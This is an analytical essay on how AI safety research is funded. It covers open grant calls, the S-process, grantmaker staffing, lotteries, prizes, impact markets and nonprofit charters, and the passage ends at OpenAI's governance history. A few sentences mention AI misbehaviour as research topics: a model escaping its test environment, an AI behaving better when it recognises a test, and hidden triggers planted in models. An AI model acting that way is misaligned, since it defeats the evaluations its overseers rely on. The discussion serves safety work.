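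Open calls let people whom funders don't already know compete for grants. Grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, offered $1 million in the summer of 2026 and received 581 applications. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, but the money ran out after 33, so nearly two-thirds of the endorsed projects got nothing. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding the other 58 would have cost another $1.8 million, only about 0.1% of the $1.85 billion in donations expected across the field this year.

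Applicants faced similar odds at Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, whose grants programme covers many causes besides AI. It funded 42 of 654 applications, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Alexander admitted turning down some great ideas because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable supporting them.

Applying also takes up rejected applicants' time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a fellowship that covers one year's salary and attracts 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. Together they use more research time than the fellowship provides. If each applicant to Grantmaking.ai also spent a day applying, they spent about 2.3 working years in total. At $100,000 a year, that time was worth $232,000, almost a quarter of the money on offer.

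Shorter forms reduce this waste. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, offers grants of up to $20,000. Its application form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants get a decision in five days on average. At 15 minutes each, 581 applications would take less than a month of one person's time. BlueDot doesn't need to know as much about each applicant because the average grant under this scheme is only about $3,000. A bad grant of that size wastes little money, though it could still fund something harmful.

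### The S-process, step by step

The S-process is designed to combine several experts' judgement without making them agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, developed it with the team that now runs Lightcone Commons. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the S stands for "simulation" because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of delegating the money before anyone spends it.

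Each evaluator states how much good the next dollar would do at each project, and how quickly that value falls as the project receives more money. The funder does the same for the evaluators, stating how much he values letting each one direct the next dollar. Everyone can revise these numbers during the round as they discuss the applications.

In a simplified example, the software hands out $600,000 in steps of $100,000. Ada and Ben are evaluating a theory group, a training programme and a team that audits AI models. The table shows how much each of them values each project's first, second and third $100,000.

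| Project | Ada's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10, 6, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Training | 7, 5, 3 | 8, 4, 1 |
| Audits | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

The funder values Ada's first three decisions at 10, 8 and 6, and Ben's at 9, 7 and 5. The software picks the evaluator whose next decision the funder values most, so Ada and Ben take turns. On each turn, the money goes to the project that evaluator values most, given what every project has already received.

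| Step | Evaluator | Theory | Training | Audits | $100,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | 10 | 7 | 3 | Theory |
| 2 | Ben | 0 | 8 | 9 | Audits |
| 3 | Ada | 6 | 7 | 1 | Training |
| 4 | Ben | 0 | 4 | 7 | Audits |
| 5 | Ada | 6 | 5 | 0 | Theory |
| 6 | Ben | 0 | 4 | 5 | Audits |

Audits receive $300,000, theory $200,000 and training $100,000. Training gets the least even though it is the only project that both evaluators like. If the software had averaged their values instead, each project would have received $200,000. The S-process therefore favours projects with one enthusiastic supporter over projects that everyone thinks are fairly good. That suits a funder looking for rare successes, but it also helps a project that one evaluator has overrated.

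The funder can also use the numbers to decide where additional money should go. If the funder found another $100,000 and let Ada decide, the money would go to training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used this feature to advise other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* describes a simulation of what the evaluators would have done with another $5 million.

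Evaluators can also gain by hiding what they want. If Ada says she values training's first $100,000 at 5, not 7, she funds theory on her second turn. Ben then pays for training, because he values it at 8 and more audits at only 7. Ada adds a second $100,000 to training on her last turn, and each project finishes with $200,000. By her true values, Ada's total rises from 27 to 32, while Ben's falls from 31 to 30. This is the public-good problem again, because each evaluator hopes the other will pay for what they both want.

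Lightcone Commons tries to deal with this by having donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. A donor giving $10 million and another giving $5 million would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. But the first donor could still save $200,000 by pretending not to care about it. Donors can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money, which helps them choose well but also helps them guess what others will fund without them. Lightcone Commons calls its rule imperfect but good enough, and that may be right if donors expect to deal with one another for years.

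### What happened in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that its main 2026 round would give away $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants. Even without Dustin Moskovitz's share, Jaan Tallinn's $34.10 million exceeded the top of the estimate. In an earlier round, SFF recommended $21.29 million, just above an estimate of $9 million to $21 million.

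The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2026 round had three groups of evaluators, called tracks. SFF expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $31.22 million, nearly eight times the upper figure. The Main Track directed $13.49 million, within the $10 million to $20 million forecast in the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The Fairness Track directed $8.02 million. A "Synthetic Mean Recommender" directed the remaining $10.40 million. This is presumably an artificial evaluator that averages the human ones and so helps projects with broad support.

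These estimates weren't fixed budgets. All three tracks were to consider every application that was guaranteed a place in the round, and the funders could decide how far to trust each evaluator. Tallinn and Moskovitz probably trusted the Freedom Track's evaluators more than the organisers had expected. Donors who find more good projects than they expected should give more, so exceeding the estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, but it means applicants had very little idea how much money was available.

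The way the round was run caused more trouble. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which administers the grants, said the process had led to "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delayed decisions. His company had declined to handle some grants that evaluators recommended. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. SFF also withdrew one recommendation after it was announced, because of the recipient's public statements.

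SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their views on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and has named only four of the nine. It says the panel had no power to decide, and that its earlier messages were wrong to say the panel could approve or veto grants. The funders had asked experts for their judgement and built software to combine it, but the administrators then applied a test that the numbers didn't include. The administrators may have been right about every grant they refused, but evaluators would have had less reason to protest if they had known about the test from the start.

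The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million, before it closed. Its outgoing managers partly blamed the decline on institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. These were among the small, unusual grants the fund existed to make. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee and had published no grants by November.

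### Money per member of staff

Manifund's figures also allow a rough calculation of how much money each funder expects to move for every full-time member of staff in 2026.

| Funder | Expected 2026 ($m) | Staff | $m per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 3 | 83 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 2 | 22.5 |
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 75 | 13.3 |
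| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | 18 | 11.1 |
| Macroscopic | 100 | 11 | 9.1 |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 64 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Manifund | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The staff figures are estimates, and they leave out part-time evaluators. If each of Lightcone Commons' 15 evaluators did a quarter of a full-time job, its money per staff member would fall from $22.5 million to about $8 million. The OpenAI Foundation's staff figure includes only the three people it has publicly named in this area, and the foundation is hiring. Coefficient Giving's 75 staff include a share of its operations and communications staff. Counting only the 43 people on its AI teams gives $23 million per person.

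A high figure can be reasonable, since one person can responsibly give $40 million to a few well-known organisations, while a fund that makes $15,000 grants needs many more decisions per dollar. At Coefficient Giving, though, $13.3 million a year per grantmaker works out at about $7,400 per hour of work. Hiring another grantmaker for $300,000 a year, including overheads, would be worthwhile if she made $13.3 million of grants just 2.3% more valuable.

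### Looking back at old grants

Published evaluations of past safety grants are scarce. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that six had gone better than expected, five about as well as expected and six worse. He couldn't find enough information to judge the other six. That is a respectable record for speculative grants, but he made these judgements alone, mostly from what the recipients had visibly produced. Nobody seems to have published a similar review of the much larger grants made since then.

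Astral Codex Ten publishes follow-ups on its grants. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a grantee who worked on voting reform in Seattle reports that voters narrowly approved a different reform from the one the project wanted, and that the city will start using it in 2027. The grantee finds it hard to say whether the new system is better than the old one, or even what to measure. The effect of a research grant on AGI is far harder to assess than a vote in one city.

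In November, Nathan Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, asked readers which of the FTX Future Fund's grants had done the most harm (*What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, 2026). He worries that the field may be returning to the loose regranting of 2022. His question is a good one, but somebody should have answered it years ago, before donors began giving out much larger sums in similar ways.

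### Who checks the grantmakers

Donors can take their money elsewhere if they think a grantmaker is choosing badly, but they hired grantmakers because they couldn't judge the research themselves. Grantees know more about the research, but they have a strong reason to avoid criticizing their funders. Other experts could check grantmakers' decisions if they knew what had been funded.

Funders' public records of their grants are often incomplete. Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out even its $160 million grant to Resolution, and the Long-Term Future Fund's public list is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million. In August, Manifund started a database called Trace that covers $3.5 billion of safety funding, but it can match only 9% of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated total to particular grants.

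The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its grants but doesn't name everyone who chooses them. Three of its twelve evaluators in 2025 were anonymous, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. In 2026, two of the twelve were. Anonymity protects evaluators from angry applicants and may let them be more honest, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when someone's recommendations keep turning out badly.

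Young would like a way to report problems that takes account of their effects on the whole field, but he can't see how to stop it from discouraging people from speaking or acting freely. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied that AI safety needs something like a court to settle allegations. A court could deal with a grantmaker who lied or abused his position, but it would be much less useful against an honest one with poor judgement, which is probably the more common problem.

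### Whether more funders would help

Having several funders gives good projects more chances. If each funder has a 50% chance of missing a good project, three independent funders will all miss it only 12.5% of the time. But harmful projects also get more chances. If each funder has a 10% chance of approving one, the chance that at least one of the three approves it is about 27%. Having more funders is therefore a good idea for ordinary research, where a failed project wastes some money, but a worse idea for work that could backfire, such as research that makes AI more capable. Funders should at least ask one another why they turned down a project of that kind.

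The calculation assumes that funders think independently, but these funders often don't. Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander have all evaluated grants for SFF, and all three now do so for Lightcone Commons. Alexander also runs Astral Codex Ten's grants. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. Good evaluators are scarce, so it makes sense to use the same people more than once, but an applicant who fails to convince them may gain little from applying to three funders instead of one. SFF has asked for suggestions of new evaluators on LessWrong, but most of the people it reaches there will already know the current ones. A new donor could add more by hiring evaluators from outside this circle than by copying its methods.

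### Publishing reasons and predictions

When grantmakers publish their reasons, others can point out what they missed. It is also harder for the grantmakers to claim afterwards that a failed research grant was really meant to train people. But writing the reasons takes time, and public reasons are less candid, since few people will write publicly that they doubt an applicant's character. Applicants will also learn which arguments work and repeat them. A page of reasons is surely worth writing for a large grant, but probably not for a $3,000 grant that takes minutes to decide.

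Predictions are easier to check than reasons. The post *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* examined how likely each of 18 public funding proposals from July 2026 was to reach a concrete result with none, part or all of the requested money. For ControlAI, the result was a sitting member of parliament signing a campaign statement. For Transluce, it was a leading developer or government institute documenting its use of Transluce's tools in an official evaluation. If a $100,000 donation raised the chance of the Transluce result from 20% to 30%, the donor would pay $1 million per expected success.

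This gives grantmakers a record that donors can compare, so donors can see who is always too optimistic. But nobody knows how much safer AI gets when an institute uses a new tool. The method also had to leave out community spaces and projects that raise awareness, because no such result suited them. Predictions are safer for testing a grantmaker's judgement than for setting targets for the people he funds. If forecasts decided the grants, Holmström and Milgrom's problem would return, and ControlAI would collect signatures from the politicians who are easiest to persuade.

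### Drawing lots

If experts can reject weak applications but can't rank the strong ones, a funder could choose among the strong ones by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 with small grants for unconventional medical research, after reviewers check that each proposal is suitable. In a survey of applicants to the scheme, 63% found the lottery acceptable and 25% didn't.

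Grantmaking.ai could have awarded its 33 grants by lottery among the 91 endorsed applications. Reviewers would have saved the time they spent choosing, and having friends among them would have helped an applicant less. But the best project would have had a 64% chance of losing. If one project in a hundred produces most of the value and reviewers can sometimes recognise it, a pure lottery gives up a lot of value for fairness. Letting each reviewer guarantee grants to one or two favourites before the draw would reduce the risk of missing the best project.

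A draw would also create a fair comparison between applicants who got money and similar ones who didn't. Two years later, the organisers could check how many people in each group were still working on AI safety and what they had produced. With 33 winners and 58 losers, they could probably detect a large effect, such as 70% still in the field against 40%, but not a small one. The comparison would show whether the grants had changed what people did, which the field's funders mostly don't know, though not whether AGI had become any safer. The follow-up would be almost the only added cost.

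## Whether paying for results can replace trust in experts

Experts struggle to predict which research will succeed, so some people want donors to pay for it after it has worked. Donors then don't need to know which applicants are talented, and they lose little or nothing if the research fails. But someone still has to decide what counts as success.

### Four ways to pay for results

Suppose a donor wants a device that shows whether a data centre is only running AI models or also training new ones. Countries that had agreed to slow AI development could use it to check on one another.

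The donor could offer a prize, such as $5 million for the first team whose device passes a published test. She pays nothing if every team fails, but she has to write the test before anyone has built the device. If a team finds a loophole in the test, she may have to pay for a device that doesn't work.

She could instead use milestone payments, splitting a $1 million grant into four stages of $250,000. She would pay for the first stage upfront and for each later stage only if the team completed the one before. If one team in five completes the first stage, and all of those teams finish the rest, she spends an average of $400,000 per team instead of $1 million. But she needs a test for each stage, and teams will aim for whatever she measures. The conditional part of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is similar, but it depends on hiring and computing needs, not discoveries.

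With an advance market commitment, the donor would promise to buy, say, 2,000 devices at $5,000 each from any company that met her specification. A company could then build a factory knowing it had a customer. The donor would have to choose a price and quantity as well as a test.

With retroactive funding, a donor doesn't need a test in advance. She announces that she will reward useful work, waits, and then asks a judge which work deserves money. Alexander (2022), in *Impact Markets*, points out that it is much easier to see what did work than to predict what will. It is obvious now, for example, that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't. It is rarely that obvious whether AGI safety research has worked.

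### Who can afford to enter

A prize is worth entering, on average, if

chance of winning × prize > cost of entering

If a researcher spends $150,000 on work that has a 20% chance of winning a $1 million prize, the expected winnings are $200,000 and the expected profit is $50,000. But the researcher has an 80% chance of losing the $150,000.

That loss matters much more to people with less money. Suppose two equally good researchers have savings of $2 million and $200,000. Economists often assume that people would risk halving their wealth only for at least an equal chance of doubling it. On that assumption, the richer researcher would enter for a prize of about $880,000, while the poorer one would need about $51 million. Someone with savings of $100,000 couldn't pay for the work.

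An investor could pay the $150,000 in return for part of the prize. At a 20% chance of winning, she would need $750,000 of the $1 million to break even. If she doesn't know the researcher and thinks the chance is only 10%, she would need $1.5 million, more than the whole prize. So the unknown researchers a prize is meant to attract may be the hardest to finance.

Some contests attract far more spending than the prize seems to justify. Twenty-six teams spent over $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, which one of them won in 2004. They were also competing for fame and future business. *Pulling on AI safety with money* (2026) proposes billions of dollars in safety prizes in the hope of attracting investors in a similar way. But much safety research has no customers, so the prizes would have to cover more of the cost.

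An impact market brings investors into retroactive funding. They buy shares in a charitable project at the start, and donors buy the shares from them if it succeeds. In Alexander's example, each project costs $1 million and a quarter of them succeed, so a donor who picks at random spends an average of $4 million per success. An investor who is right half the time spends $2 million. If the donor pays her $3 million for each successful project, both are $1 million better off per success, on average.

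The donor does worse if everyone can see that a project is good. She might pay $5 million for something she could have funded directly for $1 million, with the profit going to whoever bought the shares first. One reviewer of Alexander's proposal mentioned an AI safety researcher on an ordinary six-figure salary whom foundations might value at $10 million a year. Paying for the value of the results could cost more than ten times the salary and produce no extra research.

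### How retroactive funding can reward harmful projects

Suppose a safety project has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of good, a 10% chance of doing $30 million of harm, and an 80% chance of doing nothing. On average it does $1 million of good and $3 million of harm, so the world loses $2 million, before counting the cost of the work.

If donors pay the full value of successes and nothing for other results, the project's backers have a 10% chance of receiving $10 million, or $1 million on average. If the project costs $400,000, they expect a profit of $600,000, even if they know it does more harm than good on average.

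Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, identified a severe flaw in retroactive funding, where shares in a disastrous project are worth nothing, the same as shares in a useless one. They were especially worried about work on extinction risks, where a project might publicise a dangerous idea or intensify the race between AI developers. Ordinary grants can also support harmful work, since a project needs only one funder's approval. But a grantmaker who cares about the harm will refuse such a project even when an investor who cares only about profit would back it.

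Betting against the project wouldn't help. Its shares are worth $1 million on average to someone who cares only about the payout, so anyone who bets that they are worth less should expect to lose money.

Denis Drescher, who was building an impact market with two colleagues, replied that prize contests have the same flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes. He also noted that anyone with money and a large online following can already reward risky projects. His team was willing to remove dangerous projects and cap the value of a project's shares. A cap of $2 million would cut the backers' expected payment to $200,000, too little to cover the $400,000 cost. But the cap would also stop a harmless project with the same cost and chance of success.

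### Whether the repairs work

One proposed fix is to judge projects by what people could have foreseen. A donor would refuse to pay for a project that was a bad bet from the start, even if it succeeded. The original version would pay the lower of a project's foreseeable value and its actual value. Taken literally, that would discourage worthwhile projects that are unlikely to succeed. A harmless project with a 10% chance of doing $10 million of good has a foreseeable value of $1 million. Its backers would receive $1 million if it succeeded, so their expected payment would be only $100,000. It would be better to use foreseeable value to decide whether a project qualifies, then pay the full actual value if it succeeds.

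Every buyer also has to follow the rule. In the example, the backers will go ahead if they think there is more than a 40% chance that someone will pay the full $10 million for a success. If each of five possible buyers has an independent 10% chance of ignoring the rule, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt add that a judge who knows a project went well will tend to underestimate how risky it was. Alexander thinks spotting possible harm may be easier than predicting success, but it still requires the kind of foresight that retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

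Backers could also put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. With a 10% chance of harm, a $1 million deposit would cost them only $100,000 on average, so they would still go ahead. The deposit would have to exceed $6 million to deter them. Few researchers have that much money, and no one could put down a deposit large enough to cover an AI disaster.

Backers could also buy insurance against the harm. A fair premium for a 10% chance of $30 million in damage is $3 million, so the harmful project would no longer be profitable. This table shows what backers of the $400,000 project would gain or lose on average, compared with backers of a similar project that can't do harm.

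| Rule | Harmful project ($ thousand) | Harmless project ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for success only | +600 | +600 |
| Refuse projects that were foreseeably bad, with perfect judgement | −400 | +600 |
| $1 million deposit | +500 | +600 |
| $6 million deposit | 0 | +600 |
| Full insurance at a fair price | −2,400 | +600 |

Insurance looks best in the table, but it requires an insurer that can estimate the chance of harm and a trusted body that can measure the damage afterwards. The backers also have to buy it before the work starts, when many researchers won't yet be thinking about a later reward. And an insurer can't pay for a disaster that destroys the economy. Insurance might work for research that could expose private data, but not for research that could bring an unsafe AGI closer.

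Harm that develops slowly may be even harder to prevent. In a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, someone who designs impact markets expected current designs to make the alignment problem worse. These markets reward knowledge and software that anyone can use, and much of AI progress consists of both. A judge can see the benefits of a useful AI tool now, while any harm from reaching AGI sooner comes later.

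### What the trials have bought

The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for new ideas on how to make an AI willing to accept correction, known as corrigibility, and how to stop it from learning a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior elsewhere. The contest drew 118 entries and paid seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five of $1,000. The prizes averaged less than $1,000 per entry, or about two and a half days' pay at $100,000 a year. A contest on that scale can collect ideas people already have but can't pay for months of research.

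The FTX Future Fund offered much more in September 2022, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its views about the future of AI. FTX went bankrupt two months later. Nick Beckstead, who had left the fund, then wrote in an update to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) that the prizes would very probably never be paid. Entrants who had already done the work bore the loss. A donor can protect entrants from this by giving the prize money to an independent body at the start.

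Alexander tested an impact market on a small scale in 2023, promising at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects. Investors backed 18 projects, and five judges valued the results. *Impact market mini grants results* reports that 17 of the projects lost money and the other returned 25 times the original investment. An investor who put the same amount into each project would have gained at least 39%. That fits the theory that a few big successes pay for many failures, but the gain depends entirely on one project.

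A larger market in 2024 offered more than 50 proposals in fields from AI alignment to biotechnology, and its possible buyers included the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund. The projects had already failed to win ordinary grants, so many of the obviously good ones were missing. *Manifund Q1 Retro* explains that investors also found the projects hard to compare because they covered so many subjects. Manifund's founder recalls in *What happened to impact markets?* that it was set up to "make impact markets happen". The Future Fund gave $500,000 for the idea in 2022, but Manifund now gives out money in advance, through regranting.

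The Corrigibility Research Fund combines grants with retroactive prizes. Max Harms, who manages it, planned to split at least $200,000 about equally between the two in 2026, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). The grants help researchers start work when they couldn't afford to wait for payment, and the prizes can reward work once others can see that it is good.

*Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that applicants for the fund's first grants asked for about $2.5 million in total, roughly 19 times what it gave out. The eight winning projects got $1,500 to $35,000 each. According to Manifund, the fund has also paid $75,000 in retroactive prizes and hopes to pay more than $60,000 in December. Nobody has to apply for a prize, and the same work can win again in later years if it proves more important than it first seemed.

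Donors to this fund still have to trust an expert. Harms himself looks for work that deserves a prize, though Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the fund, has the final say. He won't reward himself, his family or anyone at MIRI, where he works, and he won't fund work he expects to speed up AI noticeably. He can judge a finished paper better than a proposal, but he can't yet know whether the paper will help control an AGI.

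Experts may not agree on whether a result is good or bad. One reader told Harms that public work on corrigibility does more harm than good, because nobody has a realistic plan for ensuring that the people who control an obedient AI use it well. Harms replied in the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* that he had already set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility. That suggests he is fair, but a judge who agreed with the reader would have paid for very different work.

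The largest of these offers is for an action by AI developers, not a discovery. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is advertising a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading developers. The inspectors would check models before release for security risks, such as a model escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If others give $10 million, the prize reaches its $20 million maximum.

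The prize has no deadline. Organisers of an inspection can ask in advance whether their plan would qualify, and SFF will consider grants to help them prepare. It is easy to check that an inspection took place but much harder to check that it was thorough, so two companies could satisfy a loosely written rule with a superficial inspection. The money alone is also unlikely to persuade a developer, since $20 million is less than five hours of Anthropic's recent spending on computing and infrastructure. The prize could matter more as a public challenge, or to people who try to broker an inspection.

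### Why a vaccine is easier to specify than a safe AGI

The best-studied advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in young children. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of early doses for poor countries. Manufacturers were paid from this fund only for supplying vaccines that met set standards of safety and effectiveness. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. That estimate doesn't show how many of those children would have been vaccinated if donors had spent the money differently.

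The donors knew what they wanted to buy because a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000. They mainly needed companies to make suitable versions and supply enough doses. Even so, the think tank that designed the commitment spent perhaps $1 million to $2 million on the plan, according to a rough estimate in *Pulling on AI safety with money*. Buyers have since used the same approach for carbon removal, through a $925 million fund launched in 2022. Vaccines can be bought by the dose and carbon removal by the tonne, but safety research has no similar unit.

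A vaccine trial compares people who got the vaccine with people who didn't, and the results usually apply to similar people elsewhere. But a safety method has to work on AI more capable than any researchers have tested. An AI might also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a vaccine can't do. If a vaccine fails, doctors can withdraw it and try another, but the first serious failure of an AGI might leave nobody able to correct it.

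A donor could leave the hard parts of the specification to judges, but entrants can't be sure what they have to do. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes an earlier contest run by XPRIZE, which organises large technology prizes. New rules introduced midway drove many teams out. Several of the rest met the published criteria, but the judges failed them on subjective grounds and awarded no grand prize. A dispute like that would make investors less willing to back entrants.

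### What donors can buy this way

Oscar Delaney, in *AI safety prizes* (2026), thinks prizes suit problems where the winner is hard to predict and a solution is easy to check. He thinks they are most promising for devices that verify how data centres use their chips, and poorly suited to policy research. The table applies the same two criteria to several kinds of safety work.

| Work | What a donor could check | What the check could miss |
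|---|---|---|
| Devices that verify how a data centre is used | Whether a prototype works and resists tampering | Whether governments will install it |
| Mathematical proofs | Whether a computer accepts the proof | Whether real AI systems fit its assumptions |
| AI control | How many planted attacks by a strong model a weaker one catches | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |
| Interpretability | Whether entrants find a trigger hidden in a model | Whether the method works on dangers nobody planted |
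| Inspections between developers | Whether one took place under independent supervision | Whether it was thorough |
| Alignment theory | What experts think of the finished work | Whether it will work on an AGI |

Small prizes of this kind already exist. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a hidden trigger in a model. Delaney warns that a prize for one approach to interpretability could be out of date within a year because the field changes so quickly.

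Prizes may also become less useful for the problems that are easiest to specify. A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money* pointed out that AI can already work on problems whose solutions can be scored reliably. A donor who can state a theorem exactly might do better to pay for computing, as Resolution did when AI agents wrote its proof for about $135,000. The post's author replied that prizes should target problems where success is clear but partial progress is hard to score. Verification devices fit that description well, since a donor can specify what they must do without knowing how to build them.

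Delaney also mentions a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, which a varied panel of safety researchers would award only if they were highly certain it had been solved. He doubts that one big prize is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Few researchers could afford to work for years towards such a prize, and the panel would have to decide whether an AGI was safe before anyone had seen how it behaved in the world. Retroactive prizes can reward good alignment papers and attract newcomers, but donors will still need to pay most alignment researchers in advance and trust someone to choose them.

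## Whether a charter can hold an AI developer to its purpose

A donor who can't judge research, even after it is finished, could look for an organisation that has little to gain by cheating her. This is one reason charities exist. OpenAI began as a charity, and Anthropic has written a public purpose into its charter and given power over its board to an outside trust.

### Why donors trust nonprofits

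The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard explanation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Suppose a woman pays a relief organisation $100 to feed people abroad whom she will never meet. She can't tell whether they got $100 of food or $40. If the organisation has owners, they can keep the other $60. The law forbids a nonprofit to pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann called the non-distribution constraint. The people in control could still waste the $60, but they can't legally pocket it, so they have less reason to cheat.

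The rule doesn't stop a nonprofit from making a surplus or paying high salaries. OpenAI paid its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was purely a charity. Hansmann pointed out that the rule also makes it hard for a nonprofit to raise large sums, because it can't offer investors a share of its profits.

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer showed in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) that the constraint weakens the motive to cheat without removing it. In their model, a founder takes customers' money and then decides how much of the promised quality to deliver. A company's owner keeps whatever she saves as cash. The head of a nonprofit can spend it only on perks such as a nicer office, shorter hours or a favourite project, which are worth less to her than cash. A simple version, with a term added for how much money is at stake, gives this:

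share of promised quality delivered = b ÷ (d × s)

Here b is how much the founder minds breaking her promise, d is what a dollar of savings is worth to her, and s is how expensive quality is. Suppose b is 0.3 and s is 1. A company's owner, for whom d is 1, delivers 30% of what she promised. The head of a nonprofit, for whom d is 0.5, delivers 60%. But if quality becomes ten times as expensive, the nonprofit delivers only 6%, much less than the company did at the original cost.

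Nursing homes are a good place to test the theory, because many residents can't judge or complain about their care. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that compared nonprofit and for-profit homes. In 40 of the studies, all the significant differences favoured nonprofit homes, while in three they all favoured for-profit homes. So nonprofit status probably does some good, at least where nobody stands to make billions by cutting corners.

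To judge whether a developer's structure will hold under greater pressure, it helps to know who can amend the rules, who can dismiss the leaders, who can withhold the next round of funding, and who can sue if the leaders ignore the purpose.

### OpenAI as a charity, 2015 to 2019

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors could amend its rules, dismiss its leaders and choose new directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it was registered, and California, where it operated, could sue it if it misused charitable assets. Donors usually can't sue a charity over how it spends an ordinary gift.

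Money was the weak point. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but the organization received only around $130 million in donations. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. A board seat is a sensible way for a donor to deal with work she can't judge from outside. But Karnofsky had only one vote, and he wasn't detached. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic with five others, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

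In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, promising that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and the Charter gave no outsider the right to enforce the promise.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company under the charity's control that could sell stakes to investors and give stakes to staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant.

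Donations couldn't cover the computing bill, so OpenAI moved its research into a company that could pay out profits. The charity was still banned from doing so. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the cap on their returns was supposed to limit how strongly they pursued profit.

A cap that high has little effect until an investor nearly reaches it. Someone who invested $10 million could earn up to $1 billion. While her stake is worth $200 million, she gains as much from a rise in the company's value as an ordinary shareholder would. Employees with stakes had the same motive, and the charity's directors depended on those employees to do the research.

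### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The charity's board still had full power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need any shareholder's consent, and Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, had no seat on it.

After OpenAI's directors removed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his removal put that deal at risk. Altman returned four days later, and most of those directors left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's AI.

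The episode showed that the board couldn't make Altman's dismissal last, though it wasn't a clean test of whether a board would put safety ahead of profit. Money was only part of the reason, since many employees trusted Altman and the directors explained themselves badly. But the board had no way to keep the staff or replace Microsoft's computers. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That threat had little force because the staff could continue their work at Microsoft, where no charity would oversee them.

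### The 2025 restructuring

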